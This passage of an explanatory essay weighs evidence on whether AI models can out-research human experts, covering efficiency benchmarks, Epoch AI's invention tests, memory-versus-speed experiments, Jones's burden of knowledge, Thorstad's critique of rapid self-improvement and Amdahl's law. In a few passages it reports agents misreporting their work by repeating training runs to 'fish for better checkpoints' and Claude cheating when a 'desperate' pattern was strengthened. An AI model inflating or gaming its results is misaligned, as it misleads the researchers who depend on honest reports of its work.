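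In each of the eight tasks, the model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding model and limits. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. If a model needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 20 hours, they counted it as twice as efficient.

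Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they were reaching good results much sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts' had doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

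Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by how new they were. None of these submissions contained a part that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Among the human submissions, 72% combined known parts without changing them. The tasks evidently didn't require much invention, so this result can't show that people are more inventive.

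The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Models also did worse when they had to judge their own progress. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

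The tasks also supplied the problem to solve, which people doing real research have to find. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with the papers that people later published. Experts rated the AI proposals that nobody later pursued as less feasible and less likely to succeed than comparable human papers, so those proposals weren't simply good ideas that people had overlooked.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none.

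Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one did well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not match it. This is only one problem, and it is a hard test because it compares the models with an idea that succeeded, while the researchers had presumably tried others that failed.

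Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and writing short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A larger context window would not help a model that misses a finding already in the window, because the model has failed to select it.

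Models are quickly getting better at tasks relevant to AI research and development, and their abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A failure from October may be weak evidence about models a year later.

### A test that could separate memory from speed

Suppose a model with a million-token window solves a problem that a mathematician could not. The model also thinks faster, has read far more, can try thousands of approaches without getting bored, and can be run as many copies at once. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could explain the result. The Riemann proof is even harder to interpret, because Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the rest.

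The record contains even less evidence about the effects of calm. A model can carry on after a thousand failures, which surely helps with a long search. But Epoch's agents responded to failure by inflating their results, so Sotala's hope that a machine would escape motivated reasoning has not come true for them. In Anthropic's experiments, strengthening a "desperate" pattern made Claude cheat, but nobody has established whether a similar state affected Epoch's agents.

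A better test would use one model and change only how much of its earlier work it can see at once. One version might see the last 10,000 tokens, another 100,000 and a third a million. All three would get the same research problems, tools, computing power and total amount of thinking. Each would need training with its own context window, because a model used to a long window may do poorly with a short one.

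If a small memory only slows a model down, the version with the smallest context window should solve the same problems as the others when given more time. If a small memory limits what a model can solve, that version should never solve some of them, however long it runs. Researchers could then let it keep and search notes, and measure how much of the gap the notes close. They could test emotion similarly, by strengthening or weakening a pattern such as "desperate" while keeping the window the same size. If one version solved 60% of the problems and another 40%, researchers would need roughly 100 problems for each version to detect the difference reliably.

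One test comes fairly close to this design. Like GPT-6 Astra, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that saved its earlier work. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when Sol could keep its reasoning and summaries of its older moves, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it wrote about a sixth as much.

Both conditions used the same model, so broader training can't explain the gain. The result is good evidence that losing earlier work hurts performance. But two settings changed together, the task was a game, and restoring memory that a model needs is different from adding more than it already has.

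Jaffe and Sherburn varied how long Opus 5.0 reasoned without changing its context window. The model chose experiments more efficiently when it was set to reason for longer. Making it think further while experiments were running raised its efficiency by another 38%, though this second gain could be due to chance. When comparing people and machines, it is therefore easy to mistake the effect of extra thinking time for an effect of memory.

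### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a limit on research that has more to do with learning than with working memory. He argued that discoveries make later ones harder because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their career for research. They can also specialise, but then they have to work in teams to cover what one person used to know.

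Jones tested this with US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. He traced inventors from one patent to the next and found birth dates for tens of thousands of them. The age at which people first patented something rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. Jones later found that Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major breakthroughs about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start.

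Other changes, such as larger laboratories and slower careers, could account for some of these trends. The prediction that inventors start later in fields with more to learn also failed, since age at first invention hardly varied between fields. Jones argues that people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead, and patents in those fields do show more specialisation and larger teams.

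A language model largely escapes this burden. A company trains it once on more text than anyone could read, then copies it as often as it likes. A specialist in one part of number theory may need years to learn another, or may have to find a colleague and explain the problem. Claude had learned enough of both to combine them within weeks. Such broad training explains the breadth of the Riemann proof at least as well as a large working memory does, and it would give AI an advantage even if its working memory were no larger than a person's.

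### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

Predictions of the fastest progress assume that AI will improve itself. Each system would design a better one until machines were far more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this would require fast growth to continue for a long time, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it will.

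Progress may slow because good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites research by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A single slow step can also hold up the whole process, however fast the others become. Improvement also needs physical resources such as chips and electricity. And performance often grows much more slowly than computing power. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponentially more computing power to keep raising their ratings by the same amount.

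The usual reply is that the researchers would be improving too. Progress would speed up, however, only if their speed grew faster than the work each round of improvement required. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and every round doubles the speed of research. If each round takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months and the third less than seven. The rounds will keep getting shorter, and in theory infinitely many would fit into four years. If each round takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27, so progress will slow down.

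Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of this question by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham's team consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that results from one chip and quick experiments carry over to the much larger projects of leading companies.

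Thorstad's objections count against runaway growth, but the fourth premise is a much weaker claim. An artificial mind could advance knowledge ten times faster than people do without ever improving itself at an increasing rate.

### When half the work can't be hurried

Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs with extra processors, applies to research too. Suppose thinking takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 5% of the project's original time instead of 50%. The whole project then takes 55%, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. The table gives the gain for other cases.

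| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 99 times |

Pure mathematics belongs in the bottom row or below it, which may be one reason AI has had its most impressive results there. A drug trial that follows patients for five years is far above the top row, because it takes five years however much the researchers can hold in mind.

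The calculation leaves the time spent on experiments unchanged, but a better thinker may need fewer of them. Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts. If experiment time also fell by that factor, the project in the example would finish about 3.7 times faster instead of 1.8. A mind that predicted results perfectly could skip most experiments, but models can't do this yet. On *TasteVal*, their predictions of experimental scores have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction.

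Running many experiments at once saves time if none depends on another's result, but when each experiment builds on the last, a thousand laboratories are little faster than one. AI research has a further constraint, because a company must divide its chips' time between running experiments and running models that reason about them.

### Proofs that nobody can yet explain

People also have to understand a result before they can build on its ideas. On 22 November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. The search for the proof had taken six weeks, but a version in ordinary prose, which Alpöge chose not to publish, ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at two minutes a page for 40 hours a week would take about four years, and a page of difficult mathematics takes far longer than two minutes.

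Some progress doesn't need to wait for people to understand the proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Maier notes, and they now rest on a proved theorem even though nobody fully understands the proof. But the ideas in a proof are often more useful than the theorem, and people can't use those ideas without understanding them. If other AI systems use them instead, research could continue at their speed while people fall further behind.

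AI can also help people explain a proof faster. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and the guide's second version appeared two days after the announcement. It has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people also have to decide which questions to ask and which results are worth having. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance depends on how much people value them, and a machine can't settle what matters to people. A much faster prover would make these choices more important, since it could prove millions of true statements that nobody wanted to know.
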